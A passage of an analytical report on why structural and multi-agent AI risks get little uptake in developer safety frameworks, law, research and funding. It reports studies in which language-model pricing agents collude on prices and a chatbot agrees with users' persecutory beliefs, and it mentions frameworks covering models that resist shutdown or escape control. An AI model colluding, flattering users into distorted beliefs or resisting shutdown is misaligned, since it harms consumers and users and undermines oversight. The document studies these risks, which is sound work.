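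By then OpenAI had also begun to rewrite the framework itself. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the rewrite to the breach and to Astra's growing cyber capabilities. A striking incident can evidently change a framework within months, as the thin-evidence explanation would predict, and gradual harms produce fewer such incidents.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has expanded similarly. The first version, from May 2024, set thresholds for capabilities such as automated cyberattacks and noted that misaligned AI might require additional components. The September 2025 revision added harmful manipulation and models that might interfere with people's ability to shut them down. So Google DeepMind was willing to extend the framework to speculative risks, but both additions concern the behaviour of its own models.

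### Competition as a reason to promise less

Structural reasoning has nevertheless greatly changed one of these frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 because of what it describes as a collective action problem. The earlier policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

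Zwetsloot and Dafoe made much the same argument about incentives in 2019, and Critch built stories around it. Anthropic, a leading developer, accepted a structural analysis and changed its main safety document as a result, which is uptake by any ordinary standard. But the analysis led Anthropic to narrow what it promised to do alone. The policy now has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

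OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This reason for adjusting them isn't obviously wrong, and people who believe the structural analysis can't easily dismiss it. A critic could still be right that both companies are using it to justify what they would have wanted to do anyway.

Anthropic also tries to address the race in an appendix. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Anthropic is thus promising to cooperate when it has enough of a lead to do so or when everyone else is cooperating.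 These promises depend on it knowing how safe its competitors are, and it concedes that it will often lack this information.

The nearest thing to a duty to assess structural risk is also conditional, and it applies when Anthropic is already using the race between AI companies as a reason to continue. If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own are creating a high level of risk across the industry, and carries on partly because its own contribution is small, it must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards. It must also explain how this affected its decision and describe what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and an independent trust must approve the decision.

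OpenAI mostly deals with the same subject through lobbying. In a policy statement, it promises to work with other developers on common standards and to advocate international rules on when AI development should slow or stop. Its June policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) lists the economic transition for workers among its priorities. Anthropic also relies on advocacy and setting an example when it will not adopt a measure alone.

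This supports the owner explanation in a modified form. Both companies treat the industry-wide problem as one they cannot solve alone, much as Google DeepMind's researchers did when they left structural risks out of their technical plan. The companies still address the problem, but in recommendations and policy agendas, where they can discuss it without having to meet a threshold. Being unable to act alone may therefore affect how companies take up an analysis more than whether they do.

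### Single incidents and systemic risks

Laws can impose duties that no company would accept voluntarily, but they first have to define the harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in "a single incident". The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

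The phrase "a single incident" excludes gradual disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's accumulative path, however many people they eventually hurt. It also excludes some harms with an obvious culprit. If one company's AI system defrauded a million people of $2,000 each over several years, the total losses would be twice the threshold, but no single incident would come close to it.

The clause covers some structural harms. If competition led a company to release a model early and someone used it to make a weapon, the resulting attack would count. But the developer would have to assess whether the model could help make weapons, not whether competition was leading the company to release it too soon. The definition thus covers harms with structural causes but classifies them by the final event, a habit that Zwetsloot and Dafoe criticized.

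It makes sense to write a law like this because a regulator can check whether an incident happened and count the victims, which would be much harder for a gradual loss of influence. This reason is inferred from the form of the rule. If it is correct, poor testability is at least as good an explanation as missing ownership, because the law created an owner by giving developers a duty and could have made that duty wider.

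The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk more widely, as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Such a risk may affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not require a death toll or a single incident, so slow and cumulative harm can qualify.

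The accompanying code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is more specific and requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, which could include labour displacement or dependence on AI. The code leaves much of that judgement to the developer, who has little to gain from assessing more risks.

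The preamble to the Act partly explains the choice of risks. It refers to dangers that international approaches had "so far identified", such as misuse, loss of control, weapons and cyberattacks. Lawmakers were therefore building partly on earlier lists, and a risk missing from the first lists would have been harder to add to later ones. The preamble also mentions a possible chain reaction that could harm a whole city or field of activity, so the drafters had thought about how harm spreads.

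| Document | Risks that developers assess | Could slow, cumulative harm qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, automated research | Yes under the definition, but no threshold covers it |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, self-improvement | Only if it comes from a model's capability and is measurable and irreversible |
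| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | No threshold covers it |
| California's SB 53 | Help with weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, escape from control | No, the harm must come from a single incident |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation, and others that the developer identifies | Yes, if it is specific to powerful models |

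Companies that operate in both California and Europe may not keep the two definitions apart. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it complies with Californian and European rules. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the document defines systemic risk, the European term, as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, very close to the Californian test. If the report is accurate, California's narrower wording now shapes how at least one developer reads a European rule that contains no such limit.

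OpenAI and Anthropic both keep legal definitions of catastrophic risk separate from their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's Preparedness Framework may define the term differently because it is also meant to advance the science and reflect changing practice. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with statutory thresholds elsewhere. The law therefore doesn't explain why structural risks are absent from the companies' voluntary frameworks, since both companies were free to go further than the law and in other respects did.

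### Official reports and binding duties

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence that Yoshua Bengio chaired with the backing of some 30 governments, covers structural harm in a section on systemic risks, including effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. Its authors include Kasirzadeh, Davidson, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. People who write structural analyses, and one of their best-informed critics, therefore helped to write a document that governments consult. This counts against the explanation based on the authors' disciplines, at least for official reviews.

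The report creates no duties, however. It summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Most official attention to structural risks has likewise created no duties. The G7 countries encourage companies to report how they manage AI risks through the Hiroshima AI Process, but reporting is voluntary and nobody verifies the answers. Saeri and colleagues note that the version released in May 2026 includes questions about AI agents and systemic risks. A company could still complete it without naming any risk it faces.

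Existing incident-reporting rules also cover particular systems or events. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which does not publish the reports. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office. Neither rule would require a report if ten companies each shortened their safety tests by a week and nothing had yet gone wrong.

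Saeri and colleagues propose rules that would go a little further. Every large company would report on a few common risks, plus others that depend on its sector and its role in AI. Companies that use AI in their products or operations, for instance, would have to report on multi-agent risks. Experts rated these companies' responsibility for those risks at 4.7 out of 5 on average. Of the 100 largest companies, 96 use AI in this way, and only one of them currently acknowledges multi-agent risks.

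Their model is climate reporting, which shows that responsibility for a harm with many contributors can be divided among them. No company can stop climate change by cutting its own emissions, so climate change meets the usual test for a structural risk. Accounting rules addressed this by giving each company its own emissions figure, divided into the emissions it produces directly and those that come from what it buys and sells. When the United Kingdom made listed companies publish their emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut them by about 8 per cent relative to similar European companies.

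This may also explain why, in the disclosure study, seven of the 13 largest general-purpose AI developers acknowledged that AI harms the environment but only two acknowledged misalignment, even though experts held developers more responsible for misalignment. Electricity use adds up across thousands of data centres, but companies already had rules and staff for reporting their own share.

An AI race has no unit of measurement comparable to the tonne of carbon dioxide. A company could publish how long it tested each model and how often it shortened the tests because of a competitor's release, but there is no agreed standard for what to count. The climate case therefore supports two explanations. The accounting rules made each company answerable for part of the problem, and this was possible only because companies could measure their emissions.

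## Publications, funding and the authors' disciplines

Companies and lawmakers may leave structural risks out of their documents because researchers have given them little to draw on. Publication counts can help check this, but they are hard to interpret without a comparison.

### How often risk frameworks include structural risks

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 74 documents that each propose a way of classifying AI risks, and extracted 1,725 risks from them. They sorted the risks into the same 24 categories that the Delphi panel rated.

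| Category | Share of documents that include it | Share of all risks extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 60% | 5% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 51% | 6% |
| Misalignment | 49% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 41% | 4% |
| Loss of human agency | 34% | 3% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |

The average document covers eight of the 24 categories, so the average category appears in about a third of the documents. Loss of human agency appears in about that share, competitive dynamics in fewer, and multi-agent risks in far fewer. But dangerous capabilities appear in only about a quarter of the documents and are still central to the leading developers' safety frameworks, so a risk can evidently be missing from most researchers' lists and still get into company policy.

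The last column shows that the two least common categories are spread differently across documents. Competitive dynamics make up about 1 per cent of the risks and appear in 15 or 16 documents, so a typical document mentions the race only once. Multi-agent risks come from only about five documents, including the report by Hammond and colleagues, with roughly ten entries in each.

Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk, so their collection would leave out a paper devoted to gradual disempowerment or to biological weapons. They ran their main search in April 2024 and have since relied on recommendations, so the collection is slow to reflect new subjects.

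Slattery and colleagues also recorded whether each document attributed a risk to people or to AI. The documents attributed 38 per cent of the risks to people and 42 per cent to AI systems. The remaining 20 per cent includes both risks that arise from people and AI interacting and risks whose cause was unclear, and Slattery and colleagues found that the documents rarely theorised such interactions. This partly supports Zwetsloot and Dafoe's complaint that analysts sort dangers by the last person or machine involved.

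### Safety papers by topic

The largest recent count comes from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), which examines how AI research treats racism. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 as mainly about AI safety. Of these, 19 (under 1 per cent) were mainly about multi-agent safety, 21 were about policy and governance, and 761 were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

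That is weak evidence of neglect, because single-actor topics also had few papers: 14 on scheming and deception, 11 on evaluations of dangerous capabilities and two on controlling untrusted AI systems. Biological risk had only one conference paper in six years, although every major developer's safety framework covers biological weapons. Developers usually publish their tests for weapons risks in reports on their own models, which Silva did not count. Structural analyses also often appear outside conferences, as forum posts and institutional reports.

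*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), which includes work from outside conferences, lists six papers on evaluating models for weapons of mass destruction, 11 on models' awareness of themselves and their situation, and 13 on their ability to act autonomously. These are established topics with groups clearly responsible for them, so a dozen papers on a structural topic would not be unusually few.

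Silva also chose a narrow definition of safety to match the one in developers' frameworks. It covers misalignment, misuse and loss of control but leaves out systemic risks. A paper on how AI changes the labour market would probably count as ethics or general machine learning, so the 2,182 papers cannot show how much anyone has written about economic disempowerment.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is an older count that covers only the developers. It includes 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024, of which 31 were about improving human feedback and 19 about interpretability. There were none about multi-agent safety, but also none about controlling untrusted systems.

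Even that zero was partly a result of how papers were classified. DeepMind had built Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI agents cooperate, and had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their search missed such work, for instance when a paper's title had none of their safety keywords or its first author worked elsewhere.

Delaney and colleagues also predicted that companies would have little incentive to do more. If one AI system fails, it is clear which developer to blame, but if several fail together, it may not be clear who was responsible. This prediction is the ownership explanation. Google DeepMind later published a paper on networks of agents and contributed to the $10 million fund, which counts against the explanation for at least one company. However, Delaney and colleagues also expected companies to profit from agents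 that cooperate well, and this incentive has grown as companies have started selling agents.

### Neglected, new or published under another name

A small number of papers could mean that researchers are ignoring an important subject, that the subject is new, or that the work exists under a different label.

Good evidence suggests that part of the subject is new. As late as December 2025, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) described itself as, to its authors' knowledge, the first study to focus on AI, systemic risk and interaction between agents together. If newness explains why the subject is taken up less, papers on multi-agent safety should now be increasing faster than safety papers in general. That is a demanding test, because Silva found that conference papers on safety rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Silva counted 19 multi-agent papers across all six years, a total that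 could hide a recent surge.

Another reason for the delay, according to Hammond and colleagues, is that researchers have not yet made even a single advanced AI system safe, and doing so for several interacting systems is strictly harder. A researcher who starts with the simpler problem is not necessarily neglecting the harder one. But this reasoning could postpone multi-agent work indefinitely, since nobody expects to solve the simpler problem soon.

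Work under other names is also easy to find, though a search for "AI safety" would miss nearly all of it. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) notes that research on multi-agent systems has a long tradition, even though AI safety focused mostly on single agents until recently. Economists have studied pricing algorithms that learn to collude, and financial researchers have studied the 2010 "flash crash", in which interacting trading programs helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. Political scientists wrote about arms races and oil-rich states long before anyone applied those ideas to AI.

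Silva cites several papers that found that filters meant to remove toxic language harm speakers of African American English. The harm came from a safety measure, but the papers described it as an ethics problem. A count of safety papers therefore misses some research on the side effects of safety work.

Most of economists' work on collusion responds to questions other than those about advanced AI, so it doesn't count as uptake of a structural analysis of advanced AI. It weakens the claim that nobody understands these mechanisms, but not the claim that AI developers and their funders make little use of that understanding.

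### What the grants show

Funding is harder to count than papers. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) was partly intended to show funders what others had already funded and how much they had paid, but it describes this as something that "proves to be hard".

The clearest figure for structural work is the fund of up to $10 million for multi-agent safety. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has put several times as much, £59 million, into one approach to making individual systems safe. Its Safeguarded AI programme aims to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. These two grants don't show how much all funders together spend on each kind of risk.

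The comparison does show that funders can support research even when companies publish little on it. Delaney and colleagues found only two company papers on safety by design, the category that includes mathematical guarantees, and expected companies to do little more work on it. A public agency funded the work anyway. The agency's mission is to fund ambitious research, and a programme to build one kind of system gives it a definite product to pay for.

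Multi-agent research also has its own institution, the Cooperative AI Foundation. In 2024 its board included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Allan Dafoe, so leading developers were more interested in the subject than one would guess from their publications. Research on gradual disempowerment seems to have no comparable fund with a published budget. This fits Kulveit's expectation that funders would be hard to persuade, but the comparison would miss small grants to individual researchers.

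### Who wrote the structural analyses

If technical readers neglect structural work because outsiders write it, structural analyses by machine-learning researchers should be taken up more than those by other authors. But the main authors are less like outsiders than this explanation implies.

| Work | Authors' training or posts | Uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | Political scientists; Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind | On the reading list of a popular AI safety course |
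| Critch (2021) | A mathematician working on AI safety at Berkeley | Long forum debate; Google DeepMind's safety plan cites Critch's work |
| Kasirzadeh (2024) | Posts in philosophy and software at Carnegie Mellon, and at Google DeepMind | A paper-length critique by Jedlička |
| Kulveit and colleagues (2025) | Kulveit is at Charles University in Prague; co-authors Duvenaud and Krueger are machine-learning professors | Conference position paper; forum debate; cited in Google DeepMind's plan |
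| Hammond and colleagues (2025) | 44 authors, nine with posts at Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta | Government guidance and a research fund on the same subject |

Critch's worry that interest came mostly from the humanities and social sciences no longer fits the people who write these analyses.

Hammond's report has the most authors at AI companies, and its subject has attracted the most money, as the disciplinary explanation predicts. But the Cooperative AI Foundation published the report and also helps pay for the fund, so part of this apparent uptake is the foundation continuing its own programme. The spread of AI agents would also have increased interest regardless of who wrote the report.

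The other rows fit the explanation less well. Two political scientists made the argument about competition that Anthropic later used when it rewrote its safety policy, although Anthropic may have reached it independently. Kulveit's paper had machine-learning professors among its authors and still met the resistance that Kulveit described. From five works that differ in subject, date and length, one can conclude only that technical authors are not enough to secure funding and that an idea can spread without them.

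An author's employer may matter more than their discipline. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Company papers had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1 per cent, even after adjusting for topic. Both groups do technical research, so this gap is unlikely to reflect prejudice against social scientists. Companies have more computing power and better-known models, and their papers may be more useful to other researchers.

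### Citations and co-authorship between fields

The best bibliometric evidence on divided fields concerns AI safety and AI ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* examined 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that 95.4 per cent did not engage substantively with the other field. Three-quarters of the ethics papers never referred to safety research, and 60 per cent of the safety papers never referred to ethics research.

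Safety researchers mentioned ethics more often than ethics researchers mentioned safety, the opposite of what one would expect if technical readers were simply dismissing outsiders. Safety researchers were also less often openly hostile, with 0.34 per cent of their papers rejecting the other field's framing, against 1.48 per cent of ethics papers. But most of the mentions were superficial, and researchers who think little of a field may just not write about it. A language model scored the papers, and when the study's researchers scored a subset themselves, they agreed with it only modestly until they had read its reasons and revised some of their own scores.

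In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 conference papers on safety or ethics and mapped collaborations among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two. In 83.1 per cent of collaborations, both authors belonged to the same group (safety or ethics), significantly more than chance would produce.

The study's other results look weaker beside its own baselines. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors were on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a small elite. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having very many co-authors, whatever their field. The separation between the fields is real but modest. Chains of up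 to five steps connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. Just over half of the 4,564 authors had used keywords from both fields in their papers.

Ethics is also a poor stand-in for social science. Silva found that about two-thirds of ethics papers appeared at mainstream machine-learning and language-processing conferences, so many of their authors are computer scientists. Structural analyses are not confined to ethics papers either. In the sample for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collusion between AI agents appeared as a concern almost exclusively in safety papers. These studies show that two neighbouring fields can work on related problems and mostly ignore each other, but they do not show that this happened to the authors in the table.

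### Distrust of outsiders or an unusable form

The disciplinary explanation combines two claims that call for different remedies. If readers discount an argument because of who wrote it, a famous co-author would help. If they respect the author but have no way to use the work, the author needs to write something different.

Roytburg and Miller describe the second problem in AI ethics, where engineers may agree that a system should be just or inclusive but not know what to change in the model or its training. Structural analyses can have the same weakness. For example, Critch advises reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, but an engineer would not know from this what to build.

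The kind of evidence safety researchers use makes this worse. Silva found that 93.8 per cent of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while only about 1 per cent studied people and 0.8 per cent drew on systems in use. Ethics papers studied people about ten times as often. A claim about how voters or companies will behave over several decades is hard to turn into an automated test, even for a machine-learning professor. This part of the disciplinary explanation is close to the poor-testability explanation, since readers lack an experiment they know how to run.

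Kulveit and Kasirzadeh provide a rough comparison, because both also co-wrote Hammond's 44-author report. Their own papers describe how a society could lose control. Hammond's report divides its subject into three kinds of failure and seven risk factors, and suggests research for each, such as testing whether agents collude or simulating how errors spread through a network. This gives a technical reader much more to do. The subject and most of the co-authors also differ, so the format cannot fully explain the later funding.

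Google DeepMind's paper on networks of agents has both advantages, since its authors work at a leading developer and it proposes controlled markets that engineers could build. The company announced the multi-agent fund six months later. The announcement fits both versions of the disciplinary explanation, so it does not distinguish between them. A better test would be a structural paper by little-known social scientists that included a working simulation, or a purely conceptual one by famous engineers.

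## Experiments and field measurements

Researchers can already test parts of the structural argument. They have studied how AI agents set prices and share resources, how people defer to chatbots, and whether employers hire fewer people for work that AI can do. These studies take months or a few years, and none tests the last step of the gradual disempowerment argument, in which people permanently lose their influence.

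### Agents that set prices

One structural claim is that AI agents can harm the public even when each does what its owner asked. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested this by simulating two competing firms that let GPT-4 set their prices. In each of 300 rounds, each firm's agent received the recent prices, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written in the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

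Over 42 runs, the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. At the competitive level, neither firm could earn more in a single round by changing its price. With one version of the instructions, the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues then returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. The agent set substantially higher prices, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was one cause of the high prices. The researchers have since found similar results with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

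Real competitors differ from each other more than two copies of GPT-4 do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
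| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one that wants immediate profit | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its competitor's prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The effect almost disappears with five sellers, so it is less worrying in markets with many competitors than in markets where two or three firms use similar agents.

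How a firm uses its model also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they chose a new price every round after seeing the full history, including the competitor's prices. When agents worked from summaries and only occasionally updated a range of likely prices, their prices moved towards the competitive level when they faced each other. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the risk of high prices. This supports the structural claim that some harms depend on how systems interact and can't be found by testing one system alone.

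Evidence from real markets comes from older software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in their pricing. Stations with no local competitor did not increase their margins. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. In an earlier working paper, Assad put the increase at 28 per cent where two competing stations both adopted it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews similar evidence from other markets, including pricing patterns on Amazon that look like unspoken collusion.

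The petrol study is good evidence that the harm comes from interaction, since one station's software made no difference by itself. But this also means that either of two competing stations could probably have prevented the increase by refusing the software, so the case barely meets the counterfactual test that defines structural risk. It resembles structural risk mainly because neither station had any reason to refuse. The harm is also reversible, because a regulator could ban the software and drivers would keep all their political rights in the meantime.

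### Agents that share a resource

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger groups. They asked three commercial models to write strategies for three games. In one, players harvest a resource that recovers only if enough of them hold back. In another, they decide whether to contribute to a common fund, and in the third, whether to contribute towards preventing a disaster. Half of the 9,216 strategies were written for users who wanted to help the group, and half for selfish users.

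Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy others whose agents earned more. On a scale from the worst possible result for everyone (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent), groups of four ended up between 57 and 91 per cent, depending on the game. Groups of 64 ended up between 4 and 23 per cent, and more than 80 per cent of their users had chosen selfish agents.

The simulation is a small version of the process Critch described, in which competition leads to much the same result whoever takes each step. It shows that such a process can occur without a faulty model or a malicious user, but the result depends on people copying whatever works best. The simulation also leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty, and its agents cannot negotiate or agree on rules. Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive" because it shows where competition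 leads but not how quickly real users would get there.

Larger groups found it harder to cooperate, both in the pricing experiments and when sharing a resource. Adding sellers eventually improved the outcome in the pricing experiments because consumers benefit when sellers fail to cooperate. When people who share a resource fail to cooperate, everyone loses. The number of AI agents in a market is therefore not enough to tell whether the result will be harmful.

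More capable agents might cooperate better, a question Duvenaud left open about superhuman diplomats, but the early evidence is mixed. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups of agents failed to preserve a renewable resource in GovSim, an earlier simulation, and that stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation in related experiments. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the GovSim failures to poor reasoning about long-term consequences, a weakness that better models might not have.

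A similar problem has already occurred outside the laboratory. Willis and colleagues cite automated crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and overloaded some until they went offline. The damage was minor and the sites could recover, so this example supports the claim about shared resources but not the claim about permanent loss.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

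The field study closest to gradual disempowerment is *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Douglas, also helped write the original argument. The team used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values.

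Severe potential to distort users' beliefs was present in 0.076 per cent of conversations. In some of these, Claude agreed with users that strangers or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be about 76,000. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. Other users sent a partner or relative messages that Claude had drafted, and regretted it immediately.

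These rates are rough. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the classifier's ratings came within one level of a person's, but the scale had only four levels, so this is a fairly loose standard. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell whether this was due to a change in Claude, in its users or in the kind of person who leaves ratings.

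The ratings give some support to the argument about competition. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. If people prefer an assistant that tells them what to think, companies competing for users have a reason to provide one.

Sharma and colleagues tested part of this link in the laboratory. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to choose the best. A preference model scores answers during training by how much people are expected to like them. Choosing this way did not much change the share of disempowering answers, so the training signal neither clearly encouraged disempowerment nor reliably discouraged it.

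The study is only indirect evidence for the structural argument, because Anthropic can address the problem it measures without waiting for any other company, by retraining Claude to challenge delusions. Letting a chatbot write a break-up message also does not take away a person's income or vote, and Sharma and colleagues distinguish this "situational" disempowerment from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

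A loyal assistant could also reduce other people's influence. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a grid world to show how an assistant that gives its user more options can leave a bystander with fewer. This supports the idea that loyal AI does not protect everyone, but the evidence comes from an environment far simpler than an economy.

### The replacement of human work

Kulveit and colleagues' economic argument begins with employers replacing people with AI. The best-known evidence on this is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which uses payroll records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent relative to less exposed work, after allowing for changes that affected whole firms, while employment of experienced workers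 remained stable. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks instead of helping people do them.

Later evidence is less clear. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that companies had cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations. But fewer contracts were ending too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

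These findings can all be true. A graduate who fails to find a programming job may take another kind of job, which would reduce employment in programming without increasing unemployment. The American payroll data also cover young workers without degrees.

Even the largest of these effects supports only the first economic link, that companies use AI in place of some workers. Labour's share of national output is a more direct measure of whether workers as a group are losing income. But even a falling share wouldn't show that people had lost political influence, since governments could redistribute the money.

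### What a laboratory cannot repeat

Researchers who suspect that a single model deceives its users can recreate the situation, run it hundreds of times, and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour changes. Fish and colleagues could do nearly the same with a market of two agents, so at least some harms from interaction between agents can be tested.

The petrol study could use field data instead of a laboratory experiment because Germany has many local markets and only some adopted the software. A process that changes the whole world economy allows no such comparison. Even if countries adopted AI at different speeds, they trade, compete and copy one another, so slow adopters would still feel the effects of adoption elsewhere.

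Neither side can expect a decisive result while there is time to act on it. If people lost their influence permanently, the evidence would arrive too late for them to use. If they had not lost it by 2040, supporters of the argument could reply that the process was still under way.

More research of the same kind can remedy thin evidence but not poor testability. Economists had little evidence about language models setting prices before they ran the experiments, and more money and effort could soon produce more. But more of the same research would not test whether a loss of influence is permanent. Researchers need another way to study that step, and each of the partial substitutes has a serious weakness.

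Simulations can be repeated, but their results depend on what the researcher puts in. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (2026), Sahoo uses equations to model institutions that neglect slow dangers in favour of visible crises. In the model, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards. These timelines come from assumed relationships, so they show what the theory implies but give little reason to expect it to happen.

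Researchers could replace the equations with language-model agents that act as citizens or officials. But *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* cites a comparison with 20 human-behaviour datasets in which even the strongest models matched people only modestly. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, call for simulated environments and benchmarks before interactions between agents become too complex to control. Such tools could reveal how groups of agents fail, which is useful even if they can't show how likely a society is to fail in the same way.

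Historical cases cover real societies over long periods, but nobody can rerun them, and writers tend to pick cases that fit their argument. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, cite oil states that are unresponsive to their citizens, but Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy. In a fairer comparison, researchers would choose the cases before looking at how they turned out. They would also consider what protected people in societies where the public kept its influence.

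Leading indicators such as labour's share of output, entry-level hiring and the rate at which people defer to chatbots are measurable now, so they can provide evidence against the early links soon enough to be useful. To make them tests, supporters would have to state in advance which results would change their minds. For instance, if AI did most office work within ten years and labour's share stayed near 60 per cent, the economic link would look weak. But a sharp fall in that share would still leave the later links untested.

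### Did uptake follow the evidence?

Algorithmic pricing is a useful test of the thin-evidence explanation because both the evidence and the laws have dates.

By 2020, economists had shown that simple learning programs could keep prices high in simulated markets, and the petrol study was available as a working paper. The laws, however, followed a news investigation. In 2022, ProPublica reported that RealPage's software had helped landlords coordinate rent increases, according to *How States Are Taking on Algorithmic Pricing* (Morgan, 2026). White House economists put the cost to renters at an average of $70 a month. In October 2024, San Francisco and Philadelphia banned the use of algorithms to set rents (Arnold & Porter, *Algorithmic Pricing Bans Go Coast to Coast*, 2025). American states considered ten bills on algorithmic pricing in 2024 and 51 in early 2025. New York then became the first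 state to enact a law against algorithmic price-fixing in rental housing. Morgan describes that law as a direct response to the RealPage investigation.

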